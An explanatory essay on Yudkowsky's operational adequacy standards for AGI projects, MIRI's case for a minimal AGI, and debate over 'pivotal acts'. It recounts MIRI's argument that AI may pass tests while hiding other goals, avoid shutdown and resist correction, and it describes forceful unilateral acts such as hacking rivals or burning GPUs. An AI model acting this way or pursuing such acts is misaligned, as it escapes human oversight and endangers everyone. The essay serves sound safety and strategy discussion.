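# Does the case for one closed, secured AGI project depend on a pivotal act?

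## What the standards ask of an AGI project

Operational adequacy is a set of six minimum standards for organizations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, drew them up in 2017. They cover who commands the project, whether it can keep its research private, how well it resists theft, whom it aims to benefit, how seriously it takes the danger of its work, and how far ahead of its rivals it is. Yudkowsky believed that no project came close to meeting them.

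AGI means an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it again. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky's bar for success in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is only a significant chance that anybody survives.

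The fear behind that remark comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realized within about three years that aligning such an AI would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment.

MIRI's February 2025 essay *The Problem* gives the argument step by step. An AI with human-level generality would probably not stay at human level for long, because computers run faster than brains, developers can add hardware, and the AI could take over AI research itself. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including science and war. It would pursue goals, because finishing long, complicated tasks requires holding to an objective and working around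 obstacles. But developers have no reliable way to choose those goals. Training shapes visible behavior, and a system can behave well in tests without wanting what its developers want. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources, avoid shutdown and keep people from changing the goal.

This argument applies no matter who builds the system. A careful company would not control a misaligned superintelligence just because it had made one. If the careful company stops, a less careful one can continue.

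People disagree about how likely this is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split a similar argument into premises, gave each a rough probability, and arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. He raised that to more than 10% in May 2022. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's has an end date and MIRI's assumes that governments fail to respond. Yudkowsky wrote his standards believing the risk was close to MIRI's estimate, and some of them would look excessive to someone who put it at 5%.

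### How the list came about

The standards come from Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He wrote it in November 2017 as an informal reply to an AI researcher who had asked what qualities a "good project" would have, and what would count as minimal, adequate and good performance on each. Yudkowsky answered that he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate, but he supplied a scale of token, improving, adequate and, for some dimensions, excellent.

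The document stayed private until 30 May 2022, when Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague, published a lightly edited draft. He explained in the comments that the staff had tried several times to revise it and had never been happy with the result. MIRI had also become less confident about the best path and now put more weight on candid discussion.

The term "operationally adequate" became public earlier, when MIRI (2017) used it in its December fundraising appeal. MIRI listed much the same qualities there, without levels, and stated that no existing project had all of them. Some readers took this for MIRI's plan to build an AGI. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger explained that the list was part of a sketch of what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. MIRI's position has since changed, and its *Summary*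 (2026) describes a draft international agreement, starting with the United States and China, under which no one would build superintelligence.

### The six dimensions

The table condenses Yudkowsky's levels. A project has to reach "adequate" on every row.

| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes alignment work, or wants an AGI in every household, holds power over the project | A contract gives control of the code and ideas to the alignment-aware group instead of the board | Everyone in command, the whole board included, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is | No local authority could step in and undo safety measures |
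| Closure | Staff can leave discoveries unpublished, at moderate personal cost | A closed group inside the project keeps secrets with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it | (no such level) |
| Opsec | Random people cannot wander through the building | Encryption and nondisclosure agreements; a little brother could not steal the work | Major governments cannot steal the work silently without a nonroutine effort | Military-grade or national-security-grade protection |
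| Common good commitment | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge, and voice vague support for sharing the benefits | Leaders explicitly favor being nice to people and eventually building a good intergalactic civilization | An explicit long-run commitment to humanity's considered wishes, and real moral humility in the short run | (no such level) |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI does not automatically obey its owner | The safety group's work is neither obvious nor wrong; leaders expect some extra effort | The project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it, under a technical lead with almost unlimited say | (no such level) |
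| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | Can reach an unusual goal a year or more before the field | A two-year lead over anyone else | One project that much of the field regards as the one to join |

Trustworthy command covers both legal ownership of the work and the practical ability to copy, run or delete it. Yudkowsky counts a running AGI as part of that property. He gives Larry Page and Elon Musk as examples of the wrong people to be in charge. He describes Page, Google's co-founder, as expecting AGI to be friendly of its own accord and so likely to see alignment as keeping the AI chained up. He writes that Musk, then on OpenAI's board, apparently wanted in December 2015 to release superhuman AI as open source. Overruling staff is part of an ordinary company board's role, but an adequate board for an AGI project would not object if the technical leaders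 kept a means of erasing the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish. Bensinger adds in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that non-technical leaders must be unable to interfere when technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project.

Closure concerns what a project's own people release, and opsec (operational security) concerns what others take. At the token level of closure, somebody always objects that a rival will publish the same idea in six months anyway, and a researcher who withholds it looks arrogant. Improving and adequate closure differ in how widely people agree to it, so a closed group inside an otherwise open organization is only improving. A reader posting as Ofer pointed out that even with adequate closure and excellent opsec, researchers can quit and join or found a competitor, taking what they have learned with them.

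Yudkowsky's standard for "adequate" opsec is that theft should be hard to carry out *silently* and *without a nonroutine effort*. A government that mounted a special operation, or didn't mind being noticed, might still succeed. The practical measures are screening all members in the way governments do for security clearances, posting guards in the server room, and running AGI code on machines with no outside network connection instead of on Amazon's cloud. He rates military-grade security one level higher, as "excellent", but doubts that seeking it would help, because any body able to deploy that kind of force would be hard to trust with command of the project or with the common good.

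Common good commitment has a short-term part, the welfare of people alive now, and a long-term part, which Yudkowsky calls "transhumanist astronomical goods", meaning roughly a vast future civilization whose members may have enhanced or non-biological minds. For the long term he wants something like coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. In the short term he wants the project to show restraint by not doing everything that seems like a good idea, and to put first not destroying humanity "or wounding its spirit". The standard includes more ethical theory than its name suggests, since a project devoted to human welfare but opposed to any postbiological future would not reach even the improving level.

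Yudkowsky calls the alignment mindset dimension "the real killer". It requires a technical lead with a security mindset, the outlook of a good computer security expert, who asks what assumptions a system's safety rests on and how each could fail. The lead must be able to invent deep new safety measures as old ones break, and everyone else must expect the work to be terribly dangerous. People who lack this depth cannot tell who has it, so a new project will lack it by default. Yudkowsky concludes that, as the world stood in 2017, filling the role essentially meant trusting him or Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, though he would not rule out a project under Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. This is awkward for a standard, because outsiders cannot independently check whether a project meets it, and Yudkowsky is one of the very few people he considers qualified to judge.

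The main resource is the project's lead, meaning how far ahead it is of the next project in time. In his opening summary, Yudkowsky asks for a lead of a year or more over less cautious competitors, but on his scale he rates a one-year lead as "improving" and a two-year lead over anyone else as "adequate". The obvious candidate in 2017 was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which had many strong researchers and tools it did not share. Yudkowsky believed that Demis Hassabis, its head, had been deliberately seeking such a lead until Musk made openness fashionable and started an arms race.

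### One adequate project, with rivals

The standards do not call for a single AGI project for the whole world, though they are sometimes read that way. Yudkowsky rates a single dominant project, which good people join and others think it unwise to compete with, as "excellent", a level above what he requires. That project still has competitors, but they lack its money or its talent. On this dimension alone, he adds a fifth level, "unrealistic", for a single global Manhattan Project with vastly more computing power and talent than anyone else, no rivals, and ten or more extra years to spend on alignment. He tells readers not to attempt it. He argues that the attempt would produce one more dangerous competitor building unaligned AGI, and that if the project did align its AGI, the people who would probably command it would create a serious risk of suffering on an enormous scale.

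He requires at least one adequate project with a lead, though other projects may exist. The stricter figure is a two-year lead over everyone, which only one project can have at a time, so only one could be adequate. The looser figure, a one-year lead over *less cautious* competitors, would let several careful projects qualify together. Merging projects is not a quicker way to meet the standards, because the merged project takes the lower of the original projects' levels. For example, if a project with adequate closure merges with one with improving closure, the result has improving closure.

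A project may also have some chance of success without being "adequate" on every standard. Yudkowsky guesses that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind set up a closed internal group, with adequate opsec, the right alignment mindset and trustworthy command inside that group. On his own scale, that arrangement's closure would be only "improving". He presumably thought of adequacy as the point where the odds become decent.

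In 2022 comments, Bensinger supposed that MIRI would want to announce an adequate project loudly, so that people could put their resources into it.

The alignment standard partly explains why a project would need all of this. Yudkowsky writes that an adequate project aims for the minimal AGI that can do the least dangerous work required "to prevent the next AGI project from destroying the world." Taking care not to cause a disaster itself would not be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that a handful of coordinated projects could do nothing to stop someone else from building a fatal AGI three months or two years later. The 2017 project is therefore supposed to use its AGI to stop the others, with or without their consent, which is a unilateral pivotal act.

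If the secrecy, the security and the lead are meant to make a pivotal act possible, then anyone who rejects the act has reason to doubt the standards too. The dependence claim is that, unless some project must use early AGI to stop all its rivals from building dangerous AGI, there is no sufficient case for requiring a project to be closed, secured against theft by states and at least a year ahead. No single author argues this in full. It is a reconstruction from Yudkowsky's text and from critics of his strategy, such as Christiano and the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

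## What counts as a pivotal act

A pivotal act is an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he explained his ideas about alignment, and the fullest account is Arbital's *Pivotal act*. The definition excludes almost everything people do today, because very little will matter in a billion years apart from whether civilization survives and what kind of future it builds. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same timescale.

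The term caught on slowly at first. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls first hearing people discuss it in 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. Raemon suspects that most people picked up the meaning from context without reading the definition, which may be why they now use it for several different things.

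### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch it and should not. On Arbital he imagines a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers like papers they know they can finish, so one of them writes about self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work. When someone objects, the researcher answers that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slow growth could make countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to AGI. Each of these effects is possible, but the grant has funded a study of the trucking industry instead of the work on preventing extinction that the funder wanted.

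Yudkowsky doesn't count an event as pivotal if it is just one contribution among many to something broadly helpful, such as economic growth or better relations between countries. He applies this test to an AI locked up so tightly that it can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. Such a system might advance mathematics, which is useful in alignment research, but it would be a small part of all the work that goes into mathematics, and nobody knows how to save the world by learning that a particular theorem is provable. His list of events that are not pivotal includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis.

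He also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. A few aces stand for superintelligences, and many ordinary cards stand for weaker AIs such as voice assistants and chess programs. Dealing continues until a red ace (a good outcome) or a black ace (a bad one) turns up, or until some other card stops the game. However many ordinary cards come first, the aces are still in the deck. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the dealing by 1%.

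Yudkowsky also used the concept to think about AI design. He wanted to find a task that would change humanity's prospects but require so few abilities that an AI built only for that task would be much safer than a general one. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is completely safe, but nobody can use the rock for a pivotal act. The minimal AGI in his 2017 standards is an attempt to combine safety with the ability to carry out a pivotal act.

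Originally, a pivotal event was any event that made a large difference, good or bad, so until late 2021 an AI that killed everyone would have caused one. This made it confusing to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 Bensinger rewrote the Arbital page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers were by then using the term. Since then it has covered only good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win."

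### Three meanings

The 2021 wording is broad. It covers any action that decisively improves the odds, whoever takes it and however they do it.

In arguments about AGI projects, "pivotal act" usually means something narrower. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* describes it as a large task that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) describes a unilateral pivotal act, in which one team uses AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. The team might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck their hardware without directly hurting anyone, flood the media with campaigns to get them closed by legal means, or show off a powerful weapon and tell them to stop "or else". Critch counts all of these as force because they violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms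 of public communication. Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be What you Think they are* (2023) complains that many people take the term to mean a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI, when the definition is much more specific.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch named the alternative a "pivotal process". His hypothetical example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed the whole system, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each built and installed parts of it, the same outcome would result from a pivotal process.

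Critch separates a pivotal act from a pivotal process by whether the whole change comes from one agent, such as a person, an institution or an AI. The number of steps doesn't matter, because a single company could carry out a plan with a thousand steps. He wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them.

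In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky criticized Critch's immune system example, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He wrote that plans sound less frightening when they are vague, and that he talks about burning GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI) to be frank about how frightening these things are. Critch had admitted that the example needed a lot more detail, and Yudkowsky's questions are good. They show that a process can also be coercive, particularly toward countries that stay out of it. But a system that many governments agree to and run together still differs from one that a single laboratory imposes on all of them.

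### Hard cases

The three meanings often give different answers about the same event. The table gives the answers for five cases.

| Case | Decisively improves the odds? | One project stops all its rivals? | Many actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI burns every GPU once | Only if the delay leads to something lasting | Yes, until factories replace the chips | No |
| An AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed | Yes, by Yudkowsky's account | No | No |
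| A treaty halts AGI | Yes, if it lasts and governments enforce it | No | Yes |
| An AI demonstration persuades governments to act | Hard to know in advance | No, unless it is a threat | Usually |
| An AI ends the danger from rivals, but its owners then rush | Perhaps not | Yes, if it does so by stopping them | No |

The best-known example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he doesn't advocate this, though people often take it for a plan. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power an AI would need to stop everyone else, and he thinks aligning an AI to hunt down every GPU would be needlessly difficult. He chose an example he could disown because every real pivotal act he knows of is too far outside what is acceptable to discuss publicly.

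Burning the GPUs once would not meet the 2021 definition, since factories could make more. Raemon objects to people using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replies that a delay can count if it comes with a way to turn the extra time into a lasting good outcome. For example, if people had a plan that would succeed as long as humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived, an act that gave them those six years would be pivotal. Without such a plan, the act would have to delay AGI for as long as alignment takes.

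The uploading case comes from Arbital, and Yudkowsky clearly counts it as pivotal. In this case, an AI can build molecular machines, but its designers have restricted it from modeling human minds in detail. It scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as programs at 10,000 times normal speed, so they get about 27 years of work out of one ordinary day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they could check everything without hurrying, whereas before they were racing the rest of the world at equal speed. The uploading itself doesn't stop any rival, and rivals might not even know about it. If the researchers later decided that someone had to shut the rivals down, that would be a separate act.

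It is less clear whether a treaty counts. Yudkowsky lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, and a treaty that halted AGI would need similar monitoring. It is also unclear whether a pivotal act has to involve AI. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory explainer, says Yudkowsky meant only acts that use powerful AI. But his own list of potential pivotal acts includes enhancing human intelligence far beyond today's smartest people, as a separate item from anything a limited AGI might do. Under the written definition, a treaty that lasted until people had solved alignment would qualify even if diplomats negotiated it without AI, but one that collapsed after five years would have the same problem as burning the GPUs once.

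In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch proposes demonstrations as an alternative to force. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. A demonstration is normally one influence among many, so it fails Yudkowsky's test. If a single demonstration did lead directly to a lasting treaty, historians might well call it pivotal, but the company could hardly have known that beforehand. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised a more extreme case, in which one forum comment shifts the discussion and, through a long chain of consequences, leads to a solution to alignment. It's hard to say what the pivotal act was in that case. If the company instead shows the capability to its competitors and tells them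 to shut down, Critch counts that as force.

Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes the last case, in which a project ends the danger from its rivals but the world may still be in trouble. A group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from other projects. They plan to take as long as they need before launching a far more powerful AI that will shape the future. But the newest and most capable members notice that the enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away the newest members' say in decisions, so the newest members have a reason to push for a quick launch, even though nobody has properly checked the goals the powerful AI would pursue.

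Cederborg also gives a more ordinary version, in which a large population controls the limited AI and can launch the powerful one with a two-thirds vote. A faction that has the votes today but is shrinking every year might launch it before losing its two-thirds majority.

Cederborg had originally put "pivotal act" in his title, and a reader objected that anything that fails to buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky counts the fifty uploads as one, though they might not have enough time either. Cederborg changed the title and later explained that he hadn't meant to imply that launching the limited AI was a good thing. In his scenario, the launch prevents extinction by a rival's AI but could lead to something worse. The 2021 definition covers only good events, so even permanently stopping every rival may not qualify.

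### Does the concept help?

Some people would rather drop the term. A commenter on Raemon's post argued that it "introduces an artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions" and encourages people to think up heroic plans. In the deck of cards example, a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% isn't pivotal, so someone who looks only for pivotal acts will ignore it, even though forty such cards raise the chance to 90%.

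The commenter compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down safely. But most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of protection that stop one failure from leading to another, and the commenter expected AI safety to work the same way.

Bensinger replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions along the way. He argued that people can't tell from general rules about complex systems when a situation is an exception, and that those who rely on such rules too heavily will die in the exceptional case. The commenter had also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years. Bensinger thought this proved little, because AGI is new and has its own causes and effects. He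 suspected that people who stay vague about their plans feel more hopeful because they never have to face what those plans would require.

The commenter still thought a smooth turn toward safety was possible. Developers might find that aligned systems work and sell better, and ordinary incentives could then lead them toward alignment without any single event that looks important at the time. The commenter didn't claim that these incentives would be enough.

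They had a similar exchange under Critch's post. Bensinger welcomed talk of pivotal processes, but worried that plans with more steps and more participants make flaws harder to spot and invite design by committee. The reply was that thinking in terms of pivotal acts leaves out questions such as which small shifts would add up to a large one. Both sides also gave estimates based only on judgment. The reply gave a 2–5% chance that a planned pivotal act turns out to be the solution, and Bensinger gave the same chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be how it happens.

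The underlying disagreement is about whether enough small improvements are available and whether they add up before someone builds a fatal AGI. A definition can't settle that. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need the category if people could put solid numbers on how much each action helps. Raemon suggests that people who dislike the term should avoid it rather than weaken its meaning, but still ask how a plan gets humanity out of the acute risk period, the time during which someone could destroy the world with AGI and nothing reliably prevents it. Many plans that sound helpful wouldn't end that period, and it is fair to ask the question of a treaty or of forty small reforms.

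### Which meaning the dependence claim needs

The dependence claim is that the case for closure, security and a lead rests on the need for a pivotal act. In the broad sense of "pivotal act", this means only that the case fails unless someone has to do something that decisively improves humanity's odds. Almost anyone could agree with that. People who think the odds are already good have little reason to accept such strict secrecy. People who think the odds are bad want something to improve them, and a lasting treaty or fifty uploaded researchers would count. The need for a pivotal act in this sense therefore implies almost nothing about how to run an AGI project.

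A pivotal process doesn't make the claim more useful, because no single project has to get far enough ahead to impose the outcome on everyone else. Someone who hopes for such a process might still want AGI projects to guard their model weights, but would need a different reason.

From here on, "pivotal act" means a unilateral one, because the claim is worth arguing about only in that sense. Serious people who fear AGI reject unilateral pivotal acts. Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if neither the first group to build a safe AGI nor the rest of the world stops other projects, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. He still denies that the first group should use its AGI to shut the others down. If he is right, a closed project with state-proof security and a long lead no longer serves the purpose Yudkowsky designed it for.

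## How the standards were derived from the need for a pivotal act

MIRI explained the purpose of such a project in its fundraising appeal of 1 December 2017, shortly after Yudkowsky had written his standards in private. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good future, asking what would most likely have led to it, then what would most likely have led to that, until it reached something people could do at the time. The operationally adequate project comes near the end of this chain, and Yudkowsky's six standards specify what such a project needs.

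### Backwards from a good future

The derivation starts from the goal of a long-run future that is good for all sentient beings. MIRI thought people could say very little with confidence about what that future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. It concluded that humanity needs a stable period in which to develop the knowledge and judgment to make such decisions. Bensinger quoted the whole chain of reasoning in a 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's document. He said the stable period begins when nobody can any longer destroy the world with AGI, and ends when humanity has worked out how to make the long-term future go well. He compared it to the "long reflection" that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed, but thought they allowed far too much time for it. He expected a few calendar years to be enough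 if uploaded people did the thinking at high speed.

People can't take their time over such decisions while someone may be about to destroy the world, so the acute risk period has to end first. From there MIRI went back four more steps:

- To end the acute risk period, someone needs a technology that can end it. MIRI said there were several plausible candidates but didn't name them.
- The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
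- For that, someone has to build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the abilities those tasks require.
- Such an AGI would most likely come from an operationally adequate project with a lead long enough to spend a lot of time on safety. Its developers would also have to know what problem each part of their system was working on, and why the parts were safe together.

MIRI added one more step, steering researchers toward AGI designs that people can understand. It expected most other designs to need years of extra work before anyone could align them. MIRI aimed its own research at this step.

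MIRI called this its "mainline" scenario, and added in a footnote that some less likely paths also deserved a share of the world's resources. The footnote is important because a chain of steps can be unlikely even if each step is the likeliest answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps from the good future back to the adequate project has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it. Then about 26% of good futures would involve an adequate project. MIRI gave no probabilities, and it was surer of some steps than others. It expected a new technology to be necessary for ending the acute risk period, but called AGI only the likeliest way to get one.

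MIRI also left open who would run the project, which could be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration. But in its summary of the mainline scenario, a single project uses AI to end the acute risk period, and MIRI doesn't require rivals to consent. That is a pivotal act, though the appeal doesn't use the term.

### Why the AGI should do so little

The preference for a minimal AGI comes from Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017. It holds that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the AGIs after it from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky thinks a plan's danger comes from the thinking it requires from the AGI. He would rather have the AGI build molecular machines than talk governments into a ban, even though the first plan may look more reckless, because it could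 then think only about molecules. To be good at persuasion, it would have to model people in detail.

Developers can apply the same rule inside the system. It is dangerous for an AGI to search every possible field for strategies, so they might limit it to a single field for routine work. Wider searches would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit each one and check the results.

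*Task AGI* describes the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind, which follows people's orders and can finish each one with limited effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. A genie can ask its users what they meant. It doesn't have to be as powerful as possible, and explaining one task to it safely is probably easier than explaining everything people value. According to *Task AGI*, building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

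Developers still can't skimp on safety. Bensinger wrote in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that every extra ability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail, so developers should leave out what they don't need. They should also build the system to fail safely if it turns out much smarter than they intended. He wanted an AGI that doesn't look for harmful solutions, and thought it would be much worse to have one that looks for them and fails because its developers gave it too little hardware.

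Several people questioned the two-stage route in the comments on Yudkowsky's document. One of them, Mitchell Porter, wanted researchers to work out the theory of coherent extrapolated volition before anyone builds AGI, and then to spread it widely. Whichever project built AGI first would then already have the theory, so it would matter much less which project that was.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that small tasks are easier to align. The usual example is to have an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate without harmful side effects. Kosoy argued that "what this agent wants" may have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "harmful side effects" hides a lot of complexity. Yudkowsky replied that humans don't have a known, tidy set of wants for an AI to read off. He thought it would be much harder to train a dangerously intelligent system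 to find out what people want than to train it to accept correction.

Bensinger's answer to Kosoy was mostly about time. He conceded that the strawberry task might be harder than extrapolated volition in some ways. But he didn't believe anyone could get extrapolated volition working within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI, and by then someone else would have destroyed the world. He also considered the strawberry task about as hard as whatever an AGI would have to do to prevent that. If people knew how to align an AI for the strawberry task, he would put humanity's chance of surviving and flourishing at 10% or more.

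Bensinger hoped developers could get an AGI to think only about one small volume of space and build the machine they wanted there. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an AI building molecular machines in a one-metre cube, and ignoring everything outside it, might well release as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as smart as physically possible, but he was imagining one only slightly smarter than people, perhaps in Antarctica or on the Moon, with people watching for toxic waste.

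### The premises

No single text by Yudkowsky or MIRI lays out the argument for an adequate project as a list of premises, but put together it goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to build AGI before they can align one well enough to use it safely for a pivotal act.
2. Once one project can build AGI, others will follow within about three months to two years.
3. Nothing short of powerful AI will stop those others from destroying the world.
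4. So one project will have to hold a dangerous system for at least a year while it works out how to align it.
5. If the system gets out during that year, everyone dies.

All five are disputed, and someone who rejects one of them may not need the standards that rest on it.

The figure of "at least a year" is a separate estimate. If AGI comes before alignment, there will be some wait, but it could be a week or a decade. Yudkowsky gave the figure in his closing remarks on the standards, while describing the scenario he thought most likely. The estimate of three months to two years comes from a 2021 conversation, and even that was a best case, in which people had already solved many of the social problems around AGI. In 2017 he wrote about the next AGI destroying the world after six months.

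If these estimates are right, a project that is merely first will often run out of time, however careful it is, because a year of alignment work doesn't fit into a lead of six months, let alone three. The project has to secure a longer lead than the leading project would normally have, and keep everyone else from obtaining its work in the meantime.

### The dangerous year

Yudkowsky based his minimum levels for closure and opsec on the year when the project has an AGI but can't yet trust it with the pivotal act. Somebody who stole a copy during that year could remove the safeguards or give it far more computing power, and that could be enough to destroy the world. The thief wouldn't have to be malicious or know anything about alignment.

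In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a case in which it isn't enough for most thieves of an AGI to be responsible. The Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run theirs, but France gives its copy to three French companies, and everybody dies.

To see how much security a year like this requires, suppose the chance of theft is *p* every month, whatever happened in the months before. The chance of getting through *n* months without a theft is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates below are invented for illustration.

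| Monthly chance of theft | No theft in 12 months | No theft in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 29.2% |

If theft is fatal, only the first row looks tolerable. Many companies would probably accept a 1% monthly chance of theft, but over a year it adds up to more than an 11% chance that everyone dies. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed without the project would accept an 88.6% chance of avoiding theft for the year, and perhaps even a 54% chance. The risk of theft adds to the risk that alignment fails. A project with a 20% chance of aligning its AGI within the year would have only about an 11% chance of success if the monthly chance of theft were 5%.

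The same calculation works for leaks by staff. Suppose 150 people know the crucial idea, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of letting it slip. The chance that nobody lets it slip in a year is about 17%. If only ten people know, the chance is about 89%. This is a good reason to give information only to those who need it, as Yudkowsky's standard for adequate closure requires.

A project also can't wait until the dangerous year to start keeping secrets. If it publishes its discoveries until AGI is obviously close, rivals will by then have nearly everything they need. Yudkowsky guessed they might be only three months behind.

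A reader posting as CronoDAS objected that secrecy encourages groupthink, and that every additional person who knows what a project is doing might notice it is "about to do something stupid". This objection is serious if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, because a single mistake that outsiders might have caught could be fatal. If ten people know the secret instead of 150, a leak is much less likely, but 140 fewer people can spot an error, and the argument for closure includes no estimate of how much harm that does.

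### The lead

The standard for resources comes from the need for time. A project's lead has to cover both the alignment work and the pivotal act. For example, if the alignment work took twelve months and the pivotal act took two, a one-year lead would be two months too short.

Careful projects also tend to be slow. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), published in the same month as Yudkowsky wrote the standards, is a dialogue between Coral, a computer security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a startup building drones that buy and sell goods. The startup's founder hasn't thought much about how people might cheat the drones. Coral tells Amber that securing a truly new project adds at least two years or 50% to its development time, whichever is less. If a careless team needed two years, an equally good careful team would need at least three, and if the careless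 team needed six, the careful one would need at least eight. Coral calls this a very optimistic lower bound.

Amber hopes that good security practices might make the work go faster. Coral replies that if everyone has the same tools and insights, any fast way of doing something carefully can be turned into an even faster way of doing it carelessly. So a careful team that wants to finish first needs far more resources than its competitors, or some other major advantage. An AGI project could get such an advantage from unpublished discoveries. Closure therefore makes a leak of the AGI less likely and also keeps rivals from catching up. The rule of thumb is about drones, so it is weak evidence about AGI, but it suggests that a two-year lead is a modest requirement.

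Unless a pivotal act or something else stops the rivals, even a long lead would delay the disaster by only a year or two.

### The single veto point

If the pivotal act succeeds, nobody else in the world can build AGI without permission from the people who control the first one. If they abuse this power, nobody else will have an AGI to resist them with. The standard for common good commitment is meant for this situation.

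The preference for a minimal AGI makes the problem worse, because an AGI that decides less for itself leaves more decisions to its users. *Task AGI* calls this the obvious disadvantage of a genie. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet have any special power, but a genie's users can be tempted for as long as they use it.

Porter raised much the same worry in the comments on Yudkowsky's document. Porter thought people with such an AGI would be greatly tempted to use it for things other than stopping dangerous AI. "Anyone in such a position becomes a kind of world government," Porter wrote, and doubted that the arrangement could be stable even if the UN Security Council controlled the AGI.

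Bensinger agreed that the risks were serious, whether the AGI belonged to a company, a government or a group of governments. But he thought the comparison with past attempts to take over the world was misleading. He argued that everyone dies if nobody acts, and that if somebody does, the universe has more than enough resources for everyone, so it shouldn't matter very much who it is. The project's leaders could also hold a long public debate before building anything more powerful, or, if extrapolated volition turned out to be easy, go ahead with it soon after the pivotal act.

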